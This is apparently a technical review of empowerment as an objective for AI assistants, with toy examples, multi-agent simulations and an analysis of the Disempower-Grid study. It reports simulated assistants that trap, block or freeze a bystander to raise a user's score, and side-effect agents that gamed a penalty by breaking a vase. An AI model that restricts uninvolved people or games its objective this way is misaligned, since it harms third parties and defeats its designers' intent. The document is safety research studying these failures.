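A formula due to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, separates these cases. Cover and Chiang describe it as a capacity over functions from states to inputs. For Ann, this means scoring plans instead of single actions. One plan is "flip if Ben flips, otherwise leave it", and another is the reverse. The outcome still includes only the lamp. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* calls this method the Shannon strategy, which is optimal when only the sender knows the state. If Ann learns Ben's move in time, the first plan always leaves the lamp in its original state and the second always changes it, so she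 has 1 bit. If she learns too late, she can't carry out either plan and her score is zero.

At the doorway, the same method gives 0.32 bits even when Ann has advance warning, because no plan gets her past Ben. The method is therefore a better measure of what she can bring about, but it can't distinguish noise from obstruction.

### Telling people and taking turns

If noise comes from Ann not knowing what Ben will do, an assistant can reduce it by telling her. Suppose Ben messages her each evening to say what he will do before she acts. Her score rises from 0 to 1 bit for the lamp and from 0.32 to 0.5 bits for the doorway, and Ben can still do everything he could do before. Similarly, in simulations by Capdepuy and colleagues (2007), agents that could collide had more empowerment when they sensed more of each other's position.

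The score registers this improvement only if it includes what Ann knows. Klyubin and colleagues provide a suitable version, called contextual empowerment, in which K stands for the information available to the agent:

Contextual empowerment = Σ_k p(k) max over p(a|k) of I(A;R|K = k)

The agent can use K both to choose an action and to interpret the result, and knowing K never lowers the score. If K is empty, the score is ordinary empowerment. If K is Ben's action, Ann's score is the average of her scores for each action he might take. This can slightly exceed conditional empowerment as defined above, because she can also adjust her choices to his. In the corridor, the two values are 1.19 and 1.18 bits. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* explains that an agent needs a context-dependent score of this kind for empowerment to guide its actions, since it has to distinguish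 one situation from another.

Partial information also helps. If Ben flips his switch at random and Ann receives a forecast that is right nine times in ten, she has 0.53 bits of empowerment. She would have the same amount without a forecast if Ben kept to a script nine evenings in ten.

Taking turns can give people control without their having to predict each other's choices. Suppose Ben uses his switch before eight o'clock and Ann uses hers afterwards, when she can see the lamp. Ann then decides whether the lamp ends up on or off, so she has 1 bit. Ben can still flip his switch or leave it, but Ann can undo the effect, so it is fair to alternate who goes last. Each of them then has 1 bit on half of all evenings, whereas neither had any control when they both acted at random at the same moment. In the doorway example, Ben could follow a timetable. He could stand there for as many hours as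 before, and Ann would have 0.5 bits because she would know which hours they were.

These remedies are gentler than freezing, but they have drawbacks. Forecasting Ben's behaviour may require watching him closely. A promise from Ben helps Ann only if he keeps it, so an assistant could gain by holding him to what he announced, which is a form of scripting.

The table compares what an assistant would gain under six versions of the score. Each cell lists the gain in bits, first for the lamp and then for the doorway. At the start, Ann knows nothing about Ben's choice, and he flips his switch or blocks the doorway half the time. Scripting means persuading him never to do so, and freezing means disconnecting his switch or barring him from the doorway, with the simulation reflecting the change.

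| Model of Ben's behaviour | What the score assumes Ann knows | Tell Ann | Script Ben | Freeze Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Nothing | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0.68 |
| Fixed in advance | What she has been told | 1; 0.18 | 0; 0 | 1; 0.68 |
| Fixed in advance | Ben's action | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0.5 |
| Actual behaviour | Nothing | 0; 0 | 1; 0.68 | 1; 0.68 |
| Actual behaviour | What she has been told | 1; 0.18 | 1; 0.68 | 1; 0.68 |
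| Actual behaviour | Ben's action | 0; 0 | 0; 0.5 | 0; 0.5 |

Conditional empowerment, in the third and sixth rows, doesn't increase when Ann is told something, because it is calculated as if she already knew. The only version that rewards telling her without also rewarding scripting combines a fixed model of Ben with Ann's real knowledge. Even in that version, barring Ben from the doorway scores higher than warning Ann that he is there. All six versions reward barring him because he really is in her way, however the score represents him.

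## What simulated groups do when control is maximised

In the examples with Ann and Ben, an outside assistant decided what to change. Researchers have also simulated agents that each choose moves to raise their own empowerment or another agent's. Capdepuy and colleagues did this on a grid in 2007, and Shah and colleagues did it with swinging pendulums and a flock in 2026. Daniel Polani, who helped invent the measure, co-authored both studies. The agents sometimes limit each other's control, as the calculations would suggest, but neighbours can also give an agent control it wouldn't have alone.

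### Everyone's actions as everyone else's noise

Shah and colleagues borrow a model from radio engineering, the interference channel, in which each transmitter has its own receiver but every receiver also picks up the other transmitters. Here an agent transmits by acting and receives by reading its own sensor later. For small actions, agent n's reading is approximately

Sₙ = GₙₙAₙ + Σ_{m≠n} GₙₘAₘ + Zₙ

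Aₙ stands for the agent's own actions over the whole horizon, Zₙ for the error in its sensor, and Gₙₘ for how strongly agent m's actions move agent n's reading. The values of G come from linearising the physics around the current state, so they change as the agents move. Agent n treats everything after the first term as noise, with covariance

Kₙ = Nₙ + Σ_{m≠n} Gₙₘ Qₘ Gₙₘᵀ

Nₙ is the covariance of the sensor error, and Qₘ describes how widely agent m's actions vary in each direction. With two agents and one direction, K is the term N + g²P′ in the trolley formula.

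The Q that gives an agent the most capacity depends on its noise, and therefore on what every other agent has chosen. Iterative water-filling starts from any guess, calculates each agent's noise, divides each agent's power by water-filling, and repeats these steps with the new noise until no agent's division changes. The group has then reached a Nash equilibrium, and the capacities at that point are the scores.

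The scores can depend on where this process stops. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a trolley and divide a power of 10 between pushing it forwards and sideways, with a measurement error of 1 in each direction. The trolleys are linked, so each person's push also moves the other's trolley, g times as far. With g = 0.9, the process always ends with both of them dividing their power evenly, which gives each 0.99 bits. They would have 1.73 bits each if Ann pushed only forwards and Ben only sideways, but then either could gain a little by moving some power to the other direction.

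With g = 2, both arrangements are equilibria, and the even one gives each person only 0.31 bits. If Ann and Ben take turns adjusting, they move to separate directions from any uneven start. If they both start with all their power forwards and adjust at the same moment, they both switch to sideways and back again forever.

Radio engineers know these problems well. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, attribute such losses to the prisoner's dilemma and describe a related game in which players' adjustments settle if they take turns but never if they adjust simultaneously. *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (2008) proves that there is always at least one equilibrium and that there may be several. Shah and colleagues rely on conditions from Wang's *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling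 in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (2025). Weak enough coupling between agents guarantees a single equilibrium, but strong coupling can make the updates cycle or diverge. An agent that observes a single number, such as its own final angle, has one best direction for its effort whatever the others do, so the problem arises only when agents observe more than one number.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

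In Shah and colleagues' first experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent can apply torque only at its own hinge and observes only its own angle. An upright pendulum has high empowerment because a slight torque either way leads to very different angles later, so an agent that pursues empowerment tries to swing its pendulum upright and keep it there. The agents look 1.3 seconds ahead, and a pendulum counts as upright if it is within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

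The result depends on how much torque each agent has. When one is much stronger, it tends to stand up and stay upright, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When the two are about equally strong, both can stand at once and score well, though each generally scores lower than a dominant agent does. No selfish agent stood up with a torque limit below about 0.5 in the simulation's units.

When both agents pursued the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum stood under a much wider range of conditions than before, including some in which it was too weak to get up by itself. The more torque the right-hand agent had, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still stand. If the pendulums stayed in one position, a stronger neighbour could only lower the left-hand agent's score, because it would add more to K. The right-hand agent evidently makes up for this by pulling the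 left-hand pendulum into a position where small torques have large effects.

Agents in the model always use their full range of torque, so none of this is evidence about scripting. An agent can raise a score only by changing the positions of the pendulums, which changes G.

Shah and colleagues also don't report how much of the weaker agent's loss is noise and how much is mechanical constraint. A simpler system shows how one could separate the two. Suppose Ann and Ben each push a handle mounted on a spring, and a third spring, equally stiff, links the handles. Ann's push moves her handle two-thirds as far as it would without the link, and an equal push from Ben moves her handle half as far as her own does. If each push has a power of 10 and the measurement error is 1, Ann has 1.73 bits of empowerment without the link. With the link, she has 1.22 bits if she knows Ben's push and 0.82 if she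 doesn't. She therefore loses about 0.5 bits because the link absorbs part of her push, which is constraint, and about 0.4 because it passes on Ben's, which is noise. The same comparison for the pendulums would need one calculation without the tendon and another with the other agent's term removed from K.

### A flock that splits in two

The second experiment uses 125 agents that move at constant speed through a flat space whose edges wrap round. It builds on the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking in which each agent turns towards its neighbours' heading. Shah and colleagues also let each agent adjust its own turning, and each agent observes only its own heading.

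When no agent uses this extra control, the flock lines up and average empowerment falls steadily. Alignment, measured as 1 when all headings agree and 0 when they cancel out, approaches 1. When every agent pursues its own empowerment, alignment stays near 0 and average empowerment remains much higher. The headings still follow a pattern. The agents first form thin strands, then settle into a single band around the space and move along it in two opposing streams.

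Opposing streams might help because of the alignment rule. Suppose each neighbour's pull is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two headings, a common choice in such models. Ten neighbours flying the same way as an agent pull it back whenever it strays, so its own steering has little effect. If five of the ten fly the opposite way, the two sets of pulls cancel for small turns, and the agent's steering has more effect. On this account, an agent in an aligned flock loses much of its control because its neighbours constrain it, although their own steering also affects the agent through the same pull and adds noise.

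The average size of the published couplings is about 0.00015 among the closest tenth of pairs and some 700 times smaller in the next band of distance. Noise from distant agents is therefore negligible. The effect of nearby agents can't be worked out from the couplings alone, because it also depends on how strongly an agent's own steering affects its heading and on how much sensor error the modeller assumes.

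In another run, with 100 agents, one leader pursues its own empowerment and the other 99 pursue the leader's. The leader's score rises. The followers align with each other, giving up their own freedom of direction, and the leader flies in the opposite direction. Under the sine rule, this is an unstable balance like the upright pendulum, because if the leader turns slightly to either side, the followers' pull turns it further the same way. The followers would then amplify the leader's choices instead of obscuring them.

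Of these simulations, the leader's flock comes closest to one person benefiting at everyone else's expense. The followers restrict only themselves, unlike the assistant that Yang and colleagues tested with a user and a bystander. They can still steer, but 99 agents end up flying the same way for the sake of one agent's score.

### Other agents as landmarks

The grid simulations of 2007 show more directly how neighbours can be a source of control. In the first, two agents with rigid bodies of various sizes, many of them L-shaped, share an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap round. Both can move one tile at each step, and a move that would make them overlap fails. Each agent senses its own position and 0 to 6 bits of the other's (6 bits give the full position). Each bit has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. The score assumes the agents can't adapt their moves to where they start.

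Sensing more of the other's position raised the agents' empowerment if they could collide, but made no difference if they could pass through each other. Larger bodies also raised it up to a point, then lowered it once the agents could hardly move. The effects are tiny, since no score exceeded 0.016 bits. The results again mix noise with constraint, because the agents move at the same time and also block each other.

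Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, removes the noise by keeping the second agent still. In that model, Ann occupies one tile on a ring of six and can step left, step right or stay. Ben occupies between none and five of the other tiles and never moves. Suppose every starting position is equally likely and Ann sees both positions afterwards. Her scores in bits are then:

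| Tiles Ben occupies | Ann knows the starting positions | Ann doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann knows where they both start, Ben is just in her way, and her score falls as he takes up more room. If she doesn't, he is the only landmark on the ring. Without him, every final position is equally likely whichever way she steps, so she can infer nothing about her move from where she ends up. With him there, the direction she steps affects which side of him she is more likely to end up pressed against. If she can take several steps, she can walk until she bumps into him and count her steps from there.

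The second 2007 experiment fills a grid with more and more agents that move at random. Each senses only how many others are near it in each of four directions. At all three sensor ranges, empowerment is lowest when the grid is almost empty or almost full, and it peaks at a density in between. The density at which it peaks varies with sensor range only when agents take their current reading into account in choosing a move.

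Part of this peak is due to the choice of sensor. In an empty world, an agent that senses only other agents always gets the same reading, so its score starts at zero. The fall at high density is easier to interpret, because crowded agents can't move. Simultaneous moves by others don't affect either end of the curve, since the researchers test one agent's moves while everyone else stands still. But the experiment does not separate the effect of being blocked from that of not knowing how the others are arranged.

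Capdepuy later searched for the best arrangement of 50 agents on a 10 × 10 grid, where each agent senses the four tiles next to it. The search produced a checkerboard. An agent that stays put has no neighbours. If it steps in any direction, it has neighbours on three sides and an empty tile where it came from. Its five moves therefore lead to five different readings, and its score is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five moves.

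This works only while the other 49 agents stay where they are. If they all took a random step at once, the pattern would break up and the readings would match the moves less reliably. If they disappeared, the agent would have no empowerment at all. An assistant serving this agent would therefore do better to freeze the others than to remove them.

### Selfish agents in a crowd

In their third experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues placed 1,000 agents on a 100 × 100 grid and let them pursue their own empowerment. Each agent sensed how many others were in the 7 × 7 square around it and moved towards whichever reading had had the highest score so far. These moves rearranged the agents and so changed the scores, which the researchers recalculated after every million moves. The agents formed dense clusters with rings around them, regions of different density, and groups that pulsed between loose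 and tight. Sometimes a structure appeared suddenly and empowerment jumped, but these structures eventually gave way to others. The score in the published run never rose above 0.007 bits.

Capdepuy later repeated this with a more informative sensor. Agents moving at random had about 0.40 bits of empowerment, and selfish agents had between 0.53 and 0.60. A search for the best single rule for all agents to follow reached 1.38 bits, with the agents forming one long line that wound across the grid in stripes. The selfish agents did much worse because an agent that moves to a better position can leave its neighbours with less room. They formed dense clusters as they tried to get close to others while keeping some freedom to move, and many got stuck.

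Selfish agents can also miss gains that depend on helping each other. Capdepuy simulated two climbers who have more control the higher they are, because from the top they can descend to any level. An attempt to climb one level succeeds 10% of the time without help and 70% of the time with it. When the search improved each climber's behaviour in turn for that climber's own score, it kept cycling between solutions. Two typical solutions gave 0.66 and 1.10 bits per climber. When the search improved both climbers' behaviour together for their combined score, it usually reached 1.55 bits per climber. The selfish result may be lower partly because the score measured control only one step ahead, and the benefit of helping comes later.

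Two simpler cases from the same work involve no noise, because only one person acts at a time. In the first, Ann and Ben stand outside a bathroom that holds one person. While it is empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ann goes in, she still has 1 bit, because she can stay or leave, but Ben has none. If she waits outside, she would lose her bit if Ben went in first. If Ann cared only about keeping her own empowerment, she would therefore go in and stay there.

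The second case replaces the bathroom with a well that nobody can climb out of without help. Whoever is in the well has no control, so both people do best by staying out. But if Ben is in it, Ann has 1 bit of empowerment, since she can pull him out or leave him there. She would still have 1 bit once he was out, so her own empowerment gives her no reason to help him.

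## Testing an assistant that serves one person among others

An assistant that serves one person can take control away from someone who never agreed to take part. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants built around a single user often involve other people. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to measure how often a bystander loses empowerment in this way. It is a collection of small simulated worlds in which an assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues a separate goal.

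The design builds on an earlier experiment with no bystander. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person hemmed in by heavy blocks and an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. With four blocks around a person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that raised the person's empowerment got them to their goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that guessed the goal from a list of two also succeeded every time if the true goal was on the list, and took 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment assistant. If the true goal was missing from the list, it succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials, and in the failures it put a block on the cell the person was trying to reach. With only one person present, empowerment looked like the safer objective when the goal was in doubt.

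### A user, a bystander and some boxes

Each world in Disempower-Grid is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal by the shortest route, earn a point on arrival and then get a new random goal. Neither can walk through a box. The assistant learns by trial and error over about 1.25 million simulated steps. In the condition most relevant here, it can't see anyone's goal, and its reward at each step is the user's empowerment over the next three steps.

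Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four levels of capability. At two of them, it has a body that takes up a cell, and it can move only the boxes next to it. One of these versions can only push boxes, while the other can also pull them. An assistant without a body can move any box on the grid. The most powerful version can also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

For each level, a program generated 100 layouts. It put the user in a cell with few exits, blocked those exits with boxes, and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's route. The user therefore starts with very little control and the bystander with a clear path. This gives the assistant a lot to do for the user, but clearing the exits can easily leave boxes somewhere worse for the bystander.

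The study compares the trained assistant with one that picks its actions at random. If J is the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less, the bystander's loss is

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

The bystander counts as disempowered if D is above zero. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, for an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment and for one that inferred the user's goal.

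| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 100 layouts, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points. The small gaps between the two objectives in the top row could easily be due to chance, but the gaps of 27 and 69 points below it are far too large. The individual percentages are harder to interpret, because the definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however slight. An assistant whose effects on the bystander were tiny and as often good as bad would count as disempowering them in about half of all layouts, so rates of 43 or 56 per cent don't mean much unless the losses are also large.

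A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. The empowerment maximiser did less harm when it could move any box, possibly because it had no body and so couldn't stand in anyone's way.

### How the bystander lost control

Yang and colleagues describe four ways the assistant reduced the bystander's control: it blocked their path, narrowed a passage they needed, left them trapped, or froze them. Even neglect can count as a loss, because a random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, while a trained one may be too busy helping the user.

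In one example from the first version of the study, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which shuts the bystander in a hallway, and it never pulls the box back. It could help the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone, so it gains nothing from confining the bystander. The harm is a side effect that would happen even if the bystander added no noise to the user's score.

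Freezing is different because it acts on the bystander directly, so the freeze condition is the study's closest test of whether noise in the user's score leads an assistant to restrict other people.

The results on freezing changed between versions. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first appeared in full in November 2025, after a conference abstract about caregiving, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025). The first full version used layouts designed by hand. In its freezing example, the empowerment maximiser froze the bystander more and more as training went on, and more freezing went with higher empowerment for the user. The revised version replaced the examples with random layouts and the people trained by reinforcement learning with people who follow the shortest path. It also added a theorem and moved to an appendix a trial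 that summed the two people's scores.

The study's emphasis also changed. The first version presented disempowerment as a weakness of objectives that ignore people's goals. In the revised results, the assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander at least as often as the one that did not, at every level of capability.

### Why the empowerment maximiser froze less

Adding a freeze button made no detectable difference to the empowerment maximiser's rate of harm, which was 31 per cent without the button and 27 per cent with it. If noise from the bystander were the main problem, the button should have raised that rate. The goal-inferring assistant's rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent. The empowerment maximiser also used the button less than the goal-inferring assistant did.

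Yang and colleagues attribute this to the user's score, which modeled the bystander as acting at random, so the assistant gained nothing by stopping the real bystander.

A doorway shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose Ann can step into the doorway or stay where she is, and she can't get in if Ben steps in from the other side at the same moment. The assistant can freeze Ben while he is standing clear of the doorway. If we weight Ann's two moves equally, as the study's estimator would, her scores in bits are:

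| How the score models Ben | Ben free | Ben frozen | Gain from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random among five moves, even when frozen | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Random among five moves, but still when frozen | 0.61 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Real behaviour, with half of his possible goals through the doorway | 0.31 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Real behaviour, with his goal known to be through the doorway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top row matches Yang and colleagues' explanation. A score based on what Ben really does would be in one of the bottom two rows, and the incentive to freeze him would return. This is a prediction from the formula, and Yang and colleagues did not train an assistant on such a score.

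As with the doorway that Ben blocked half the time, only part of this gain would come from removing noise. In the third row, noise accounts for 0.19 of the 0.69 bits, and the other 0.5 comes from keeping Ben out of Ann's way. When his goal is known, he is perfectly predictable, so the whole gain comes from keeping him out of her way. People who always take the shortest route, like those in the revised study, add noise to a score only if it leaves out their goals.

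The goal-inferring assistant's behaviour fits the explanation. An assistant that helps a user reach a particular place does worse when a real bystander gets in the way, so it has a reason to stop the bystander. But the two assistants differ in their objectives as well as in how they treat the bystander, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the random model.

The random model may not be the whole explanation. Freezing Ben also keeps him where he is, and his position affects Ann's score even if the simulation then moves him at random. In the corridor example, a randomly moving Ben lowered Ann's score when the two stood side by side, but not when two empty tiles separated them. An assistant could therefore get a higher score for Ann by freezing Ben before he came close. This may have happened in the first version's example, where freezing coincided with a higher score for the user.

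Both assistants' results are also hard to explain with a single simulation. If the simulation holds a frozen bystander still, that explains why freezing lowered the bystander's measured empowerment, since someone who can't move for three steps scores zero. But the simulation would also hold the bystander still when scoring the user, which would make freezing worthwhile, as in the second row of the table. If the simulation instead lets a frozen bystander move, freezing can't directly lower the bystander's score, and the losses must come from where the bystander and the boxes ended up.

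There may also be a more ordinary reason. The assistant can't move a box during a step it spends on freezing, and for a user who starts out boxed in, moving boxes is worth much more than freezing. Training an assistant on the same layouts with a score that follows the bystander's real moves would help separate these explanations.

### What the estimator leaves out

The study's estimator draws the assistant's moves at random, like everyone else's. The score therefore reflects where the assistant has left people and boxes, but not what it will do next. If the assistant keeps blocking a doorway, the simulated assistant still moves away after a step or two, so the bystander's score recovers in the simulation even though the bystander is still blocked in the actual grid.

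The estimator also randomises the scored person's own later moves, which makes losses look small. Suppose the bystander stands at the closed end of an otherwise empty hallway and has five moves, only one of which leads along it. In three steps they can reach four different cells, so their empowerment is 2 bits. The estimator gives 0.11 bits, because after the first move the simulated bystander moves at random and makes little progress. If the assistant pushes a box in front of the bystander, both values drop to zero. The estimator correctly shows a loss, but of 0.11 bits instead of 2. When the estimator's exact differences are this small, errors from running too few simulations could change the sign of the result for a layout.

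### The theorem on local trade-offs

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a bystander loses empowerment overall. Let Q(s, a) be the total empowerment a person can expect from situation s onwards if the assistant takes action a and then carries on as usual. For each of the trained assistant's actions, they define

user's gain = Q_user(s, a; trained) − average of Q_user(s, ·; reference)

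bystander's loss = average of Q_bystander(s, ·; reference) − Q_bystander(s, a; trained)

The reference is the assistant used for comparison, and the averages run over the actions it might take. An action is a local trade-off if the user gains at least δ_U and the bystander loses at least δ_B, both above zero. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the situations it visits. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does. The theorem holds that if

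η × δ_B > ε

then the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, which already include that the assistant repeatedly takes actions that harm the bystander and that nothing else it does makes up for the harm. The user's gain, δ_U, doesn't appear in the inequality, so the same conclusion would follow for an assistant that harmed the bystander for no reason. A designer would most like to know whether maximising the user's empowerment leads to such actions, and the theorem doesn't show that it does.

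Summing the losses can also count the same harm more than once, because each loss covers the rest of the episode. If an assistant could release a trapped bystander at any of ten steps and never does, a single confinement is counted as a loss at all ten. The conclusion doesn't follow unless ε is large enough to allow for this. The definitions also give the bystander's total loss directly, as the average local loss over the assistant's possible actions at the first step.

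Yang and colleagues suggest, more concretely, that trade-offs arise at bottlenecks the assistant controls. Their evidence is 110 variations on one hallway layout, which differed only in where a key and the goals were. The empowerment maximiser disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. Disempowerment was much less common in the random layouts, which also suggests that the shape of the space matters a great deal.

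### Checking a particular assistant

A tester can check whether an assistant restricts a bystander by running the same situation with and without the assistant and comparing the bystander's options, predictability and empowerment. The tester first has to decide what "without the assistant" means.

An assistant that acts at random is a poor baseline for what would happen without an assistant. If one in ten of its actions is a freeze, and each freeze lasts four steps from its last use, the bystander spends about a third of the time frozen. A trained assistant that rarely froze anyone could then seem to help the bystander even if it had blocked their path with boxes. An assistant that does nothing is a better baseline, and running both shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

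The starting state is a poor baseline for measuring an assistant's effects, because other people change things too. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant. An agent that lost points for making the starting state unreachable took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The incentive to do this disappeared when the outcome was compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. But that comparison led another agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

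An idle assistant is still a suitable baseline for a one-off check, because the assistant isn't learning from the result. If the comparison becomes part of the assistant's training, Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, then letting both versions continue so that delayed effects show up.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) offers measures for the bystander's options and predictability, which were designed as goals for a helpful agent. *Discrete choice* is the number of states a person can reach within a given number of steps. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the person's next action, so it is low when the person is predictable. Both depend on how the person behaves, so a door the person never uses doesn't count as an option. The check should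 instead count the states the bystander could reach by trying every available action.

Suppose Ben is in the hall with four doors and normally chooses among them evenly. The three measures then distinguish several things that might happen to him:

| What happens to Ben | Rooms he could reach | Entropy of his choice (bits) | His empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone locks two doors | 2 | 1 | 1 |
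| The assistant freezes him | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant trains him to use one door | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Someone pushes him on to the next door half the time | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Empowerment alone would not detect the scripting in the fourth row, because Ben could still use any door, and counting rooms would not detect the pushing in the last row. Franzmeyer and colleagues also propose *entropic choice*, the entropy of where the person ends up, but this entropy would be 2 bits whether Ben is left alone or pushed around.

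A check for scripting needs a bystander who can adapt to the assistant, or real people observed for long enough for their habits to change. Yang and colleagues keep the bystander's way of choosing fixed, so their assistant could block or freeze the bystander but couldn't train them into new habits.

Ben can lose out even if the objective doesn't reward his loss. To test whether it does, the modeller can take a moment when the assistant has restricted Ben, undo only the restriction, and recalculate the user's score. In the hallway example, moving the box away from the bystander would lower the user's score little or not at all, so even a small penalty for trapping people might be enough to prevent the harm. If the user's score drops when Ben is released, the objective rewards the assistant for restricting him, and a small penalty may not be enough.

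The modeller should repeat this calculation with Ben moving at random, following his recorded habits, and heading for a goal. In the doorway example, releasing him lowers Ann's empowerment by between zero and one bit, depending on the model of Ben. An assistant that passes with a random Ben could therefore start freezing people after an apparent improvement, such as replacing the random model with a more accurate one.

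## Adding up individual scores

If an assistant computes only Ann's score, freezing Ben does not lower that score. One fix is to give Ben a score too and have the assistant maximise the total, E_A + E_B, which is called *summed empowerment*. Freezing Ben then reduces his score to 0 bits, because he has only one possible action. But it also removes the noise he adds to Ann's score, and her score can rise by more than his falls.

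The figures below are calculations from the definitions, except where an experiment is named. They assume that the model of each person matches that person's actual behavior.

### Freezing one of two people

Suppose Ann and Ben each act at random half the time. If each controls a separate lamp, each has 1 bit of empowerment and the sum is 2 bits. Freezing Ben's choice removes his bit and leaves Ann's unchanged, so the sum falls to 1 bit.

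With the coins in the jar, Ann and Ben each have a score of 0.5 bits. Freezing Ben lowers his score to 0 and raises Ann's to 1 bit. The sum is 1 bit either way, so the assistant has no reason to prefer freezing Ben to leaving him free.

In the example of the lamp on the stairs, neither Ann nor Ben has any control while both flip at random, so their scores sum to 0. Freezing Ben raises Ann's score to one bit and leaves his at 0. Adding the scores therefore doesn't protect Ben when the two interfere with each other most, which is also when an assistant that counted only Ann's score had the most to gain from freezing him.

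The effect of freezing one person also depends on how often people flip their switches. If both people flip theirs on a fraction q of evenings, the sum for the lamp is 2(1 − H(q)) bits, and freezing one of them makes it 1 bit. Freezing therefore raises the sum when q is between about 0.11 and 0.89, which covers everyone except fairly predictable people. With the jar, freezing never raises the sum, and leaves it unchanged only when both people are as unpredictable as possible.

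The sum does better at the doorway that Ben blocks half the time. Ann has 0.32 bits there, and Ben has 1 bit if he observes whether he is standing in the doorway. Barring him would raise Ann's score to 1 and cut his to 0, so the total would drop from 1.32 to 1. Measured by Ann's score alone, barring him was a gain of 0.68 bits. But whether the sum protects Ben depends on how many people want to get through. If a neighbour also uses the doorway and doesn't get in Ann's way, barring Ben raises the total from 1.64 to 2, because in a sum several people's partial gains can outweigh one person's complete loss.

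### How strong the interference has to be

For actions that vary in strength, there is a precise point at which holding one person still begins to pay. Take the linked trolleys again, with coupling g, and let Ann and Ben push only forwards or backwards, each with power P and measurement error N. If both push freely, the sum is

E_A + E_B = log₂ (1 + P / (N + g²P))

If one of them has to stand still, the other's score is the whole sum, ½ log₂ (1 + P/N). The two totals are equal when

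g² = √(1 + P/N) / (P/N)

With P = 10 and N = 1, this gives g² ≈ 0.33, or g ≈ 0.58. At g = 0.5, the sum is 1.95 bits when both people push and 1.73 bits when one is held still, so the assistant does better by leaving them alone. At g = 1, the sum is only 0.93 bits when both push, and the assistant gains 0.80 bits by holding one of them still.

The threshold depends on the assumed measurement error. With N = 0.01 it falls to g² ≈ 0.03, so even a push that moves the other trolley a fifth as far would justify holding one person still.

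Research on the same problem in interfering radio links suggests that the assistant would gain nothing by compromising and weakening Ben only a little. *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels* (Ul Hassan, Yuen and colleagues, 2014) reviews proofs by several groups that, when each of two transmitters has its own power limit, the total rate is highest either with both at full power or with one at full power and the other silent. *The Extremal GDoF Gain of Optimal versus Binary Power Control* (2022) confirms this for two links at every signal-to-noise ratio.

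Halfway settings can even give the lowest sum. At g = 0.6, just past the threshold, the sum is 1.67 bits with both people at full power, 1.63 if the assistant halves Ben's power, and 1.73 if it holds Ben still. An assistant that could only make small adjustments would then leave Ben alone, while one that could hold him still would do so, and tests of the weaker assistant would not reveal this.

With more people, on-or-off settings are no longer always best. In the high-power limit, the best total can exceed the best on-or-off total by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of links, according to *The Extremal GDoF Gain of Optimal versus Binary Power Control*. Finding the best setting also becomes hard. Ul Hassan and colleagues note that such problems are usually NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of links grows. A crowd can be at risk even in a simple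 case, though. If a hundred people push linked trolleys with g = 1, their scores add up to 0.72 bits, but keeping 99 of them from moving raises the total to 1.73 bits.

The assistant could get the same total of 1.73 bits by letting Ann and Ben take turns, with each averaging 0.86 bits. This seems plainly better than giving one person everything, but an unweighted sum scores the two arrangements equally. A sum that gives more weight to the worse-off person would rank taking turns higher. When interference is weak, taking turns gives a smaller total than acting at the same time, a result Shang and colleagues cite for two transmitters.

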